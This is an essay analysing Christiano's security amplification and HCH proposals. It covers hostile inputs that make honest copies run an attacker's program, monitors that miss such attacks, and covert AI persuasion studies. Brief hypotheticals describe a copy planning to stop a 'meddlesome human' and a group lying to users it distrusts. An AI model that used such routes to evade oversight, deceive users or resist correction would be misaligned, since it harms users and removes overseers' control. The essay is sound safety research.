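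Christiano saw that an attacker might construct an argument that passes all of these reviews. He called this a kind of fixed point, because moving up another level changes nothing. Such an argument would limit what security amplification can achieve. Suppose that ordinary attacks take 1,000 hours to find at first and twice as long after each round, while the fixed point takes 10,000 hours. After three rounds, an ordinary attack takes 8,000 hours, so the attacker still prefers it. After the fourth, it takes 16,000 hours, so the attacker switches to the fixed point, and further rounds don't increase the time needed beyond 10,000 hours.

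Christiano found it really hard to think of a plausible example. If a judge examines and approves of their own reasoning at every level, the argument seems to be "convincing for endorsed reasons", and he was not sure that anyone could then call it unreasonable. He still wrote that the situation needed a better understanding.

A good reply is that an argument can leave something out. For example, a report might show that a dam passed ten inspections in ten years without mentioning that the inspector worked for the builder. Each inference is reasonable. A copy who reviews the evaluation finds that others checked every step, and the copy above finds that the review was careful. None of them learns about the inspector, because nothing in the steps reveals the omission. Yet the judge would reject the argument immediately on learning this fact, so the argument is bad by the judge's own standards.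 A careful group would search for missing facts, but a search that finds nothing looks much the same whether or not there was something to find. The people who checked GPT-4's answers took this kind of failed search as support for the model.

Under Christiano's definition this is a mistake rather than an attack, so the fourth premise still holds. But that does little to protect the judge when an adversary chooses which facts the judge receives.

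Extra levels of review also help less than they seem to, because the same person fills every level and brings the same blind spots. Ideologies with their own rules for dismissing critics create such blind spots. Followers who accept such a rule will approve of a dismissal however many times they review it. Followers of two such ideologies can each endorse beliefs that contradict the other's, so approval on reflection can't guarantee that a belief is true. A careful judge does not start out with such a rule, though, and it would be hard to instil one in a few words.

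### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Christiano's proposal assumes that people who see one step at a time can tell good arguments from bad ones. Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert who had read the whole review wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert gave the claim either at least a 90 per cent chance or at most a 10 per cent chance of being true, and argued for it in both cases. A second expert then added quotes from the review that were meant to undermine the argument.

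Each case came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotes for and against it. At depth 2, several subclaims supported the main claim, and each subclaim had its own quotes. A judge at depth 2 saw only one step, either a subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims. Judges who saw the main claim had to assume that the subclaims were true and say how likely that made the main claim. No step showed a judge more than about 600 characters of evidence, while a review could run to 5,000.

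At least four people rated each step from 0 to 100 per cent, for 2,722 ratings in all. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its case passed. A step passed if one of its ratings, chosen by rank (such as the lowest or the middle one), reached a chosen threshold.

Judges could not guess which claims were true. The median rating at depth 0 was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when judges had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. For each depth, Ought then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

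| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per case | 1 | 1 | 4.2 on average |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Verdicts that were right | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The last column covers 49 reviews, because two cases had steps with fewer than four ratings. Rejecting all 49 claims would have given an accuracy of 51 per cent, so 69 per cent is a modest gain. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, since Ought chose the settings after seeing the ratings. With the middle rating and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55 per cent, and two in five of the accepted claims were false. Results at depths 1 and 2 did not clearly differ, so the experiment gives no real evidence that cutting an argument more finely improves the verdict.

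The best settings at depth 2 in effect gave every judge a veto, because a claim failed if any judge rated any step below about 23 per cent. Most judges leaned towards believing what they read, and the average rating was usually above 50 per cent even for false claims, so a majority vote would often have gone wrong. If a flawed step fools 70 per cent of judges and seven judges rate it independently, a majority accepts it 87 per cent of the time, but all seven accept it only 8 per cent of the time.

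However, vetoes also block many sound arguments. If a sound step convinces 95 per cent of judges, all seven accept it 70 per cent of the time, and a sound argument with four such steps survives only 24 per cent of the time. Ought's group rejected more than half of the true claims even at its best settings. The problem gets worse as arguments grow longer, and Ought hoped eventually to use cases of depth 5 and evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

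### What the judges missed

Ought also examined individual errors under somewhat different settings, where the group accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence behind it.

One claim, for instance, was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite the ban, but they did not connect the excitement to the statements. The reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing link, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no quote can show that something is missing. The argument about the dam inspector has the same weakness, but here it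 arose without an especially clever arguer.

In another case, splitting the text helped to create the error. The false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were childish adults. Details throughout the review made this clear, including that one of them was a college graduate, but no single 200-character quote did. Ought estimates that a judge who sees a misleading quote of this kind can think a false claim more than 60 per cent likely, while a judge who reads the whole review would put it below 10 per cent.

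Indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 rejections of true claims. For example, a reviewer can praise a film by describing its scenes at length, without writing one sentence of praise. Mistakes by the experts who built the cases contributed to eight of the rejections.

Ought acknowledged several flaws in the experiment. Its employees, who knew the purpose, wrote the claims and built the cases, and were told to choose claims that suited depth 2. The claims all stayed close to the text. Some judges rated several steps of the same case, and judges who saw subclaims could read somewhat more than those at depth 1. A more basic gap for security amplification is that no group of judges read a whole depth-2 case at once, so the results do not show whether people who see one step are harder to mislead than people who see the entire argument.

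### Does less exposure mean less persuasion?

Some studies of AI persuasion compare people who read more with people who read less, but they don't divide an argument among several people.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale. Some read a single 200-word message, while others had a conversation that took nine minutes on average. The conversation moved opinion 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52 per cent) further with GPT-4.5. The message alone therefore moved people by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversation. The comparison does not isolate length, because people in conversations could also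 raise objections and get replies.

The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than any rhetorical technique. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so other features of the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed. The claims did not need to be true, and about 30 per cent were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model and method, compared with 16 per cent on average. However, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

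*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of length more directly. AI systems competed with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for the topics and could earn large bonuses. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance. The AI also wrote an average of 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54.

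The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. It lost 4.2 points and tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of exchanges hardly changed, but the number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of how well the AI understood them. Less material therefore seems to persuade less, although the delay may account for part of the drop, because people who wait a minute and a half for each reply have more time to think of objections.

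Limiting the AI to shorter messages reduced its persuasiveness much less than it reduced the word count. The limited AI wrote less than a fifth as many words per message and still had about 70 per cent of its original effect, moving people by roughly 10 points instead of 14. Before their coaching, the debaters made only about three factual claims per conversation and still moved people by 8.3 points. If the first few claims produce most of the persuasion, shortening a long argument removes its least effective part.

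Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had made things up (0.05). Among those who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this is little help to a judge, who gives a verdict straight after reading.

### Passing mentions over eight weeks

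Persuasion in much smaller doses had much less effect in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instructions limited it to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

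The open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no vote about a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would be 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively.

Part of the gap arose because four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Among those who did receive the chatbot's assigned argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

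The two treatments differed in more than length, so not all of this should be credited to brevity. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, while the covert remarks interrupted conversations about something else. The researchers measured opinion immediately after the open conversation, but often weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for a covert remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving one was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading that figure as causal, since it depends on what people chose to talk about.

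A pilot study with the same participants suggests that attention to the topic also matters. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had similar instructions to present social media favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, several times the covert effect for basic income. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but both chatbots hid their purpose and only the one in the pilot had the user's full attention.

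The lack of evidence that AI is persuading people outside persuasion studies is also reassuring. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts it with the strong results of the studies themselves. One likely reason for the difference is that people can ignore political messages or change the subject, but a judge has to read whatever arrives. In this respect, a copy in meta-execution is more like a paid survey participant than an ordinary chatbot user.

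### From conversations to single steps

All of these people read far more than Christiano would allow a copy to see. The table uses the earlier estimates of 5.5 bits per word and one bit per character, and counts only the persuader's text or the evidence on the judge's screen.

| What one person reads | Approximate length | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| AI's messages in a full conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 1,900 words | 10,500 bits |
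| The same with short messages | 350 words | 1,900 bits |
| A single message (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 200 words | 1,100 bits |
| One step of an argument (Ought) | 400 to 600 characters | 400 to 600 bits |
| Covert remarks in one conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 54 words | 300 bits |
| Where Christiano felt "pretty unsafe" | 18 words | 100 bits |
| Where he felt "pretty safe" | 5 words | 27 bits |

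The smallest dose is 11 times the size of his lower figure, so any statement about five-word inputs is an extrapolation. The trend over the doses tested is encouraging. If AI persuades mainly by showing one reader many claims, a copy who sees a single claim should be much harder to persuade. The copy also has the narrower task of judging whether one short statement follows from two others, which usually has a right answer. Participants in the persuasion studies gave their opinion of a policy, on which reasonable people differ, and nobody asked them to look for errors.

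Average effects are a weaker guide to what an attacker can achieve by choosing among many versions of a message. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's view. At every turn, they had other models write at least 12 possible replies and sent only the one with the best prediction. Choosing one reply from 12 takes about 3.6 bits of selection. This method raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about six points to nine. The gain was much smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively. An attacker with a good imitation of the judge could choose from far more than 12 versions of a step, though limiting each step to five words reduces the number of possible versions.

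Splitting an argument into steps also protects less against a false conclusion than the number of steps suggests. If a false argument has nine sound steps and one bad one, the sound steps will mostly pass, so the group's protection depends on the judges who see the bad step. The arguer can choose where to put the flaw, and Ought's judges most often overlooked flaws that consisted of missing evidence. If the judges who see the bad step accept it and report a false conclusion, others will build on that conclusion without having seen the persuasive argument themselves.

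The persuasion studies show that shorter texts tend to be less persuasive, and Ought's experiment shows that people can catch some bad steps in isolation. Neither tested whether dividing an argument makes it less persuasive. Testing that would require an experiment in which one group reads a misleading argument whole and each member of another group reads a single step, with the same total text and the same openness about its purpose. The researchers could then compare how often each group accepted the false conclusion and how often it rejected a true one.

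## Attacks on the group when every piece looks harmless

Even if no short message could ever turn a copy against its user, the group might still behave badly. Christiano told Dai that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can itself be unaligned. He hoped to show that amplification preserves cooperation from one round to the next, but acknowledged that the argument isn't trivial.

### A program hidden in the input

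In *All of eric_langlois's Comments + Replies*, eric_langlois argued that meta-execution makes individual copies harder to corrupt but leaves the system as a whole open to hostile inputs. The reason is that meta-execution appears to be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. This objection won $3,000 in Christiano's prize contest.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Copies can imitate one by storing the tape's contents behind one pointer and the current position behind another, and having each copy apply a single rule. A group could therefore receive a program in its input and run it, even though no copy knows what the program does.

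As a toy example, suppose a city asks a group whether a dam is safe and supplies the contractor's report. A copy finds a rating guide in the report and asks other copies to apply it, as an engineer might apply a standard scoring table. The guide has two rules:

1. If the first number is 0, go to rule 2. Otherwise subtract 1 from the first number, add 2 to the second, and apply rule 1 again.
2. Find the second number in the list of ratings and report the rating next to it.

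The report gives 3 and 0 as the starting numbers, and its list of ratings has "safe" next to the number 6.

| Copy | What the copy sees | What the copy replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1, with the numbers 3 and 0 | "Rule 1, with 2 and 2" |
| 2 | Rule 1, with the numbers 2 and 2 | "Rule 1, with 1 and 4" |
| 3 | Rule 1, with the numbers 1 and 4 | "Rule 1, with 0 and 6" |
| 4 | Rule 1, with the numbers 0 and 6 | "Rule 2, with 0 and 6" |
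| 5 | Rule 2, with the numbers 0 and 6, and the rating next to 6 | "Safe" |

Every copy does its sum correctly and reports the result honestly. But the contractor fixed the answer in advance, and nobody examined the dam.

This program only doubles a number, but longer guides like it can do far more. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters are enough for any computation, if the input is suitably encoded and the rules can add 1, subtract 1 and check for zero. A budget of operations would eventually stop such a program, but as eric_langlois pointed out, an attacker could still run any program that fits within the budget, and the contractor needed only five copies.

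An obvious defense is to tell the copies not to follow instructions they find in the material. In another discussion of HCH, one participant thought there was a strong case that a group of humans ordered not to run arbitrary Turing machines would be aligned. Another replied that human society is also a group of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

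The order is also hard to obey. A group can't understand a contract without looking up its definitions and following its cross-references, which are instructions of a sort. eric_langlois mentions the lambda calculus as another way to make the argument. This formal system does little more than substitute one expression for another, but it is Turing-complete too. Copies who only replaced terms with their definitions might therefore be able to run a program.

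### Attacks built from legitimate parts

Return-oriented programming, a known attack on ordinary software, works on a similar principle. Many computers refuse to run code that arrives as data, so the attacker instead makes the computer run short pieces of its own code in an order the attacker has chosen. Researchers found enough usable pieces in a standard software library to perform any computation. Each piece is genuine, so checking for foreign code does not detect the attack. Similarly, a guarantee that no copy is corrupt does not rule out an attack that combines the work of uncorrupted copies.

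Software often acquires this ability by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of such cases, warns that almost any sufficiently complex system may be Turing-complete unless somebody carefully designs it not to be, and that this often causes serious security problems. The catalogue gives some support to eric_langlois's suspicion that any group able to answer general questions would be Turing-complete in practice.

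The comparison with software is limited because a copy can ask what a sum is for, whereas a processor executes whatever instruction comes next. Turing-completeness is also harmless in itself, since a group may need to run a program to predict what it prints. It becomes dangerous when the group adopts the output of somebody else's program as its own verdict.

One defence would be to track where each reply came from, as CaMeL does for data. Copy 5 would then have to report that the contractor's guide rates the dam as safe, which is true and does little harm. This works when the group can tell whose rules it is applying, but it is less useful when all the evidence comes from the contractor. Every honest answer then also depends on the contractor's text, and tracking can't show which kind of dependence is improper.

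In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano called the objection "an intuition pump" for why security amplification is probably harder than people might think. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that makes a conclusion plausible without proving it, and the description seems fair. The argument gives good reason to think that a group of uncorrupted members can carry out an attacker's program, but it does not show how hard it would be to find an input that makes a careful group do so, which is the difficulty security amplification has to increase.

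### What no member can see

William Saunders strengthened the objection. He argued that designers may have to accept a Turing-complete group and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work, but that if each copy sees very little, the group may also be worse at detecting and avoiding those inputs. The system as a whole could then lose the security gained for each member.

A person who read the contractor's whole report would probably notice that the rating had nothing to do with concrete or water. Copy 3 saw only one rule and the numbers 1 and 4, which could have come from a legitimate calculation. The "rich kids" in Ought's film experiment were a milder case of the same problem.

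Copies can compare sentences through pointers, but the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of sentences compared at once. A document of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. If the evidence of a trick is spread over five sentences, the group needs some way to guess which five belong together. It could first ask what each sentence is about and compare only the related ones, but an attacker would respond by making the relevant sentences look unrelated.

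Extra copies could watch the others, an idea David Udell considered in a 2022 essay on questions that might turn members of HCH against their users. The watchers would examine the working records of other copies and remove any that showed signs of misalignment, which would require roughly double the resources. But in the dam example, the watchers would see only correct arithmetic in the five copies' records.

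Watchers also face the original dilemma. If they read whole records, they may encounter the attack that everybody else avoided, and if they read fragments, they may miss the pattern the others missed. Giving them only the power to stop the work would help, because the worst a corrupted watcher could then do is stay silent or halt a harmless job. Saunders therefore identifies a real trade-off, but the group doesn't necessarily lose as much security as its members gain. That depends on how often a fuller view reveals an attack and how often it lets one succeed, and nobody seems to have measured either.

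### "What does the user want?"

A group can also go wrong without an attacker. Christiano described how a series of innocent steps could lead it to pursue a goal in a way that leaves no room for correction. In his example, a copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem reasonable, but in asking the second, the copy treats a guess about the user's values as settled.

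Suppose a group is 90 per cent sure that a user wants a holiday by the sea. Booking the right trip gains 10 points, booking the wrong one loses 50, and checking with the user first loses 1. A copy that treats the guess as fact will book at once, because it expects 10 points from booking and only 9 from asking first. A copy that treats it as 90 per cent likely will ask first, because booking at once gains only 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50).

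Christiano later suggested that the copy should instead ask what to do given that {V}, the description the group has put together, is only the copy's best guess about the user's values. The new wording, unlike the old one, gives the copy a reason to seek more information.

This surprised Dai, who had assumed that any description of the user's values would include the uncertainty about them. Christiano replied that, besides the uncertainty, the copy has to know that {V} is supposed to describe a particular person's values. Otherwise it might read "90 per cent sea, 10 per cent mountains" as a taste for both and book somewhere by a mountain lake, because it would not know there was a user to ask.

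Every later question needs the same care. Christiano said a group should never ask just for the fastest way to make the user some toast. It could ask for the fastest way that keeps the user in control, or ask for the advantages and drawbacks while it works out the method. A copy that reasons backwards from a goal and finds itself planning to stop a "meddlesome human" from interfering should recognise that step as bad.

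Good sense alone is not enough for the human judge. Christiano thought the judge would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem and avoid them. He could imagine an unusually paranoid person managing this today, but he mainly hoped that researchers would come to understand the problem better. He also admitted that he didn't know exactly what the judge should do.

This is in tension with the third premise, which requires each subquery to leave out much of the information in the query it came from. A copy that simplifies a question may well drop the reminder that {V} is only a guess. A standard reminder would add little complexity by Christiano's measure. If half of all harmless queries ended with "and list any drawbacks", the ending would add just one bit. But the reminder only helps if the copy can recognise a drawback. A copy asked to choose the shorter of two routes,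 #5 and #6, can't know that #6 is shorter because it skips the office where the user approves spending.

### Bugs in the breakdown

Dai compared meta-execution to programming because in both, people break tasks into subtasks and can make mistakes in doing so. So even a group that nobody can manipulate might have flaws that come from the procedure itself.

For example, a group might look for theft in a company's accounts by asking one copy per payment whether that payment is unexplained and above $10,000. A thief who makes 20 payments of $9,000 takes $180,000, and all 20 copies correctly answer "no". Asking more copies about each payment would not help, because the answers are already correct and the flaw is in checking payments one at a time.

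Safety questions are especially easy to split into the wrong parts. Two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together, so a group that checks them separately will approve a dangerous prescription. Checking all 190 pairs among 20 medicines is manageable, but somebody first has to realise that the pairs matter.

One suggestion in the prize discussion was to solve each problem in several different ways and treat disagreement as a warning. A second team that added up the payments to each recipient would catch the thief. If three methods each missed one trick in ten, and their misses were independent, only one trick in a thousand would get past all of them. But independence is doubtful, because copies of one person probably share habits in splitting up problems. An attacker would also look for tricks that all the methods miss.

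These bugs are more serious if Christiano was right about optimisation. He thought that a competitive AI must be able to search many possible actions for the one with the highest rating. If a flawed breakdown produces the ratings, that search may find the flaw without an outsider's help. Dai hoped that a search run by the judge would be safer than one built into the training process, since the judge knows more about the situation and can decide how many options to try and which to avoid. That could make the search less likely to exploit a flaw, but it wouldn't remove it.

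### Persuasion in short messages

Udell asked in the essay how much text it takes to change somebody's goals. Political manifestos have changed many people's goals, but a convincing case for a new worldview is much harder to fit into 280 characters, the length of a Twitter post. Udell did not rule out such a post, but argued that limiting the length of messages between copies would contain most of the damage. A copy that came across a dangerous argument in its own research could not pass the whole argument to its parent, the copy that had asked it a question.

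A commenter replied that the first 280 characters only need to make the parent ask a question that continues the conversion. The commenter agreed that this would still be difficult, but thought it much less clearly implausible. A 12,000-word manifesto would fit into about 236 messages of this length, and the parent would ask for each one.

Limiting the total amount that each copy reads during a job would block this route. If each copy could read only two such messages, none would see more than a small part of the manifesto. The argument could still influence the group indirectly, because a copy whose views have shifted slightly may ask a slanted question, which fresh copies will then answer in good faith. The group's conclusion could drift this way without any copy being fully converted. An entrant in the prize contest imagined a similar process on a larger scale, in which someone plants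 the right ideas in a few AI assistants, which start a communist revolution many rounds later.

The same commenter on Udell's essay also questioned the assumption that HCH would not mislead its users if the person it copies would not. Someone with a trillion dollars might do things they would never otherwise do, because new resources create new reasons. Similarly, a huge group might discover a danger that its users refuse to believe in, and decide that only a lie can save them in time. The group might then behave differently from the person despite having the same values, and a rule about message length does not address this.

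### An adversary outside the group

Udell proposed a rulebook as further protection. It would forbid copies from running open-ended computer searches, which might turn up arguments that no human has thought of. Copies would also decline questions about politics, threats and bargaining. Udell reasoned that people have produced few dangerous arguments throughout history, so a group that keeps to human ways of thinking should rarely encounter one.

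Dai thought Udell was overselling these measures. An outside adversary would not have to follow the rulebook, so it could run the forbidden kind of search itself, looking for a message that seems innocent but leads some part of the group to produce a dangerous question while processing it. Udell replied that the essay described a world where AI-assisted adversaries did not yet have access to the group, and that the group was not meant to withstand them.

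That is a large concession for security amplification, which is supposed to protect against attackers as smart as the best available AI. However, Dai's attack partly targets Udell's version of the group, in which each copy can research a question for hours. In a strict low-bandwidth group, the dangerous question would have to be small enough for a copy to read, and if the fourth premise holds, no question that small can corrupt anyone. The adversary would then have to arrange harmless questions into a harmful whole, as the contractor did with the report on the dam.

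Testing the small questions does not rule out such an attack. Testers could show a judge all 10⁸ permitted messages and find every response acceptable, but a group that exchanges just ten messages could produce up to 10⁸⁰ different sequences. Most of these would make no sense as a conversation, and an attacker controls the sequence only indirectly, but there are still far too many to test. Any assurance about the group therefore has to come from understanding how it breaks tasks down.

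### Patterns that spread and repair themselves

Christiano also worried that groups might select for patterns of behaviour that spread well. Some turns of phrase or ways of arguing lead readers to repeat them. If each copy that adopts a pattern passes it to 1.1 others on average, one instance becomes about 14,000 after 100 steps. If the average is 0.9, the pattern almost certainly dies out. Christiano feared that such patterns could become powerful agents in their own right, pursuing goals that none of the copies had chosen.

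The commenter cousin_it raised an extreme case in response to Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). HCH is supposed to answer every question as a person would if that person could consult HCH. The commenter noted that a "universal answer" that brainwashed everyone who read it into giving the same answer could also satisfy this definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when chains of questions never end, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one.

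Meta-execution has a limited budget, so its chains of questions end and a universal answer can't appear from nowhere. But training could preserve one that arose by accident. Each new model learns from a group of copies of the previous model, so an answer that makes its readers repeat it could pass from one round of training to the next.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Udell's essay, thought it somewhat misleading to compare failures like these to adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they matter little unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Steiner was more concerned about attractors, which are states that a system tends to move towards and return to after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A group can reach an attractor without any adversary, because human nature draws it there, but changing how the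 group works is more likely to remove attractors than adversarial examples.

An attractor has to survive imperfect copying. If a text only brainwashes people when every word is right, and each copy has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, it has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 steps. Steiner therefore thought that a precise pattern of flashing lights would make a terrible attractor, and that the most successful ones would look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11". Udell, who had thought mainly of seizure-inducing lights and their equivalents in text, found this persuasive.

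Excessive caution is one possible example. Suppose that each copy moves a probability a tenth of the way towards 50 per cent before reporting it to the copy above. After ten levels, a well-founded 95 per cent has become 66 per cent, and a well-founded 5 per cent has become 34 per cent. If one copy in the middle corrects the figure, the copies above it pull it back towards 50. Each adjustment looks like modesty, but a group with enough levels will report almost every probability as close to 50 per cent.

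Steiner's argument is convincing for a group that works undisturbed. But when there is an adversary, attractors and deliberate attacks can reinforce each other, because the attacker only has to push the group close to an attractor and the group will then move into it on its own. Choosing words at random, Christiano's defence against a magic phrase, would not help much, because a habit of excessive caution survives any paraphrase.

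Christiano thought that security and reliability amplification could probably deal with spreading patterns, since both can be applied to groups as well as to individuals. But he found the problem complicated and confusing, and said the tools for analysing it were missing. Udell understood him to expect that deliberate safeguards would benefit more from extra computing power than accidental pressures would. This is a reasonable hope for patterns that arise by chance, but an attacker can also use extra computing power deliberately.

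## What a judge who sees only fragments can no longer do

Small pieces make a copy harder to attack, but they also hide the context that people use to do ordinary work well. Saunders warned that a group working this way may overlook tricks. It may also overlook idioms, jokes and hints about what somebody wants, so it could serve its users badly even if nobody attacked it.

### Translating a sentence that nobody reads

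Dai used translation to illustrate the loss. People who learned French by hearing and reading it can often translate a sentence immediately without being able to explain how. They learned from thousands of examples, and they can use the skill only by looking at a sentence and noticing what English comes to mind. Christiano agreed that nobody can break such a skill down into steps.

A French speaker who reads "Elle m'a posé un lapin" knows it means "She stood me up", although its six words literally mean "she", "me", "has", "put", "a" and "rabbit". Six copies of that reader who each see only one word have no reason to think of this meaning.

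In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano suggested translating in two stages, from French into a description of the meaning and from that description into English. Copies would find the meaning much as in his sketch for the sentence about undisciplined children, but would also ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom. This would probably work for the rabbit idiom, because dictionaries list it. Tone is harder, because "tu" can be affectionate or insulting depending on who says it to whom and what they said before, and a fluent speaker hears the difference without knowing a rule for it.

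### A judge with a billion answers

Christiano was willing to accept such losses. He called a judge limited to the billion most common queries an "impoverished overseer". A vocabulary of 1,000 words can form a billion three-word phrases, so the limit leaves little room for longer queries.

Whether such a judge is good enough depends first on universality, the property that enough copies of a limited reasoner, suitably combined, can reach any level of ability. Computers offer some hope, because a processor with a handful of simple instructions can run any program. But the same fact is the basis of eric_langlois's objection that a group that can run any program can also run an attacker's.

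However, a universal group could reason about anything and still lack knowledge, just as a processor that can run any program doesn't come with the programs. For example, the group might not know that "lapin" means rabbit. Christiano accepted that this lack of knowledge would keep the group from ever solving some problems that a single person can solve.

The group would have to get the missing knowledge from dictionaries, databases and human experts. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the group learned a good policy for using them, and if a trained model could then store what the group found in a compact form. Any outside source may contain an attack, so the group has to weigh the benefit of consulting it against the risk. He acknowledged that this does not remove the security problem, but hoped it would at least separate that problem from training the agent.

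The permitted queries would then form what Christiano called a simple "core" for reasoning, small enough in principle to write down as a lookup table. If people are universal, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could ask in a lifetime would be one. He thought finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification works well, he gave about even odds that it will use a core that researchers understand, and otherwise expected a messy one learned from people. He expected the core to reproduce how people work on deep questions, such as which theory of rational choice is correct, rather than to contain the answers.

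### Dai's argument about helpfulness

A group that translates badly is still useful for other things, but a group that doesn't know how to help people is not. Dai argued in 2018 that small pieces would destroy this knowledge too. His argument has four steps:

1. To break down a request in a helpful way, a judge has to understand what the user means and know how to help while keeping the user in control.
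2. People cannot put much of this knowledge into words, and can use it only when they consider a whole request in its context.
3. A judge who sees small pieces therefore cannot use this knowledge, and a model that learns from the judge cannot acquire it.
4. The group could try to learn it from other people, but large pieces might corrupt those people and small pieces would again leave out most of what they know.

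Dai supported the second step by describing what he does when he tries to be helpful. He forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and, above all, the user's control over the outcome. He could not fully explain how he forms the picture or balances these considerations.

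Suppose a user writes, "Please get my sister off my back about the wedding." Anyone who reads this understands that the user wants less pressure but also wants to stay on good terms with the sister. If one copy turns it into "How can #1 stop getting messages from #2 about #3?", another may reasonably reply that #1 should block #2. Dai expected such a judge to be too literal and often to miss that a request was ambiguous. People with a shallow grasp of a language tend to miss second meanings, so the group wouldn't know when to ask the user what they meant.

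The fourth step is the weakest, because the group could learn from existing books and recordings without exposing anyone to anything. Dai had considered such sources and saw a different problem. If the copies contribute only literal-minded steps, it is unclear why developers should not train an ordinary model on the same material instead. A model that reads whole books would probably learn far more about sisters and weddings than copies who read three words at a time. But developers would then have to trust the judgment of a model that security amplification had not made any safer.

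### Meaning well and doing well

Dai later added a note to *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* saying that his use of "corrigibility" was not quite Christiano's, because he had included the ability to understand the user about as well as a person would. He defended this by noting that Christiano's own list of what a corrigible system does includes helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Christiano explained that he had meant helping to the best of the system's abilities, with no minimum standard. He also admitted that he had no simple definition and that the situation was "still pretty muddy".

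Under Christiano's narrower meaning, blocking the sister's number is only a mistake, like the bank hack. Dai's argument therefore mostly casts doubt on the group's competence, which Christiano's plan also requires. Christiano called the argument a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

He hoped to find a core that would never start working against the user as the group grew, and that would become more competent with more copies and more data, including at understanding users and noticing ambiguities. He had no hope of finding a core that was good at these things from the start, and agreed that a small core could not detect ambiguity reliably. The group would probably have to learn about the world first.

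Dai worried about the time before that happens. A system that has reached human level in other respects but understands people poorly must either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano was not convinced that such a system would be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He also doubted that its understanding of people would be unusually poor, because he thought that by then it would depend mainly on the trained model's capacity and how the model used it, and less on how poorly informed the first judges were.

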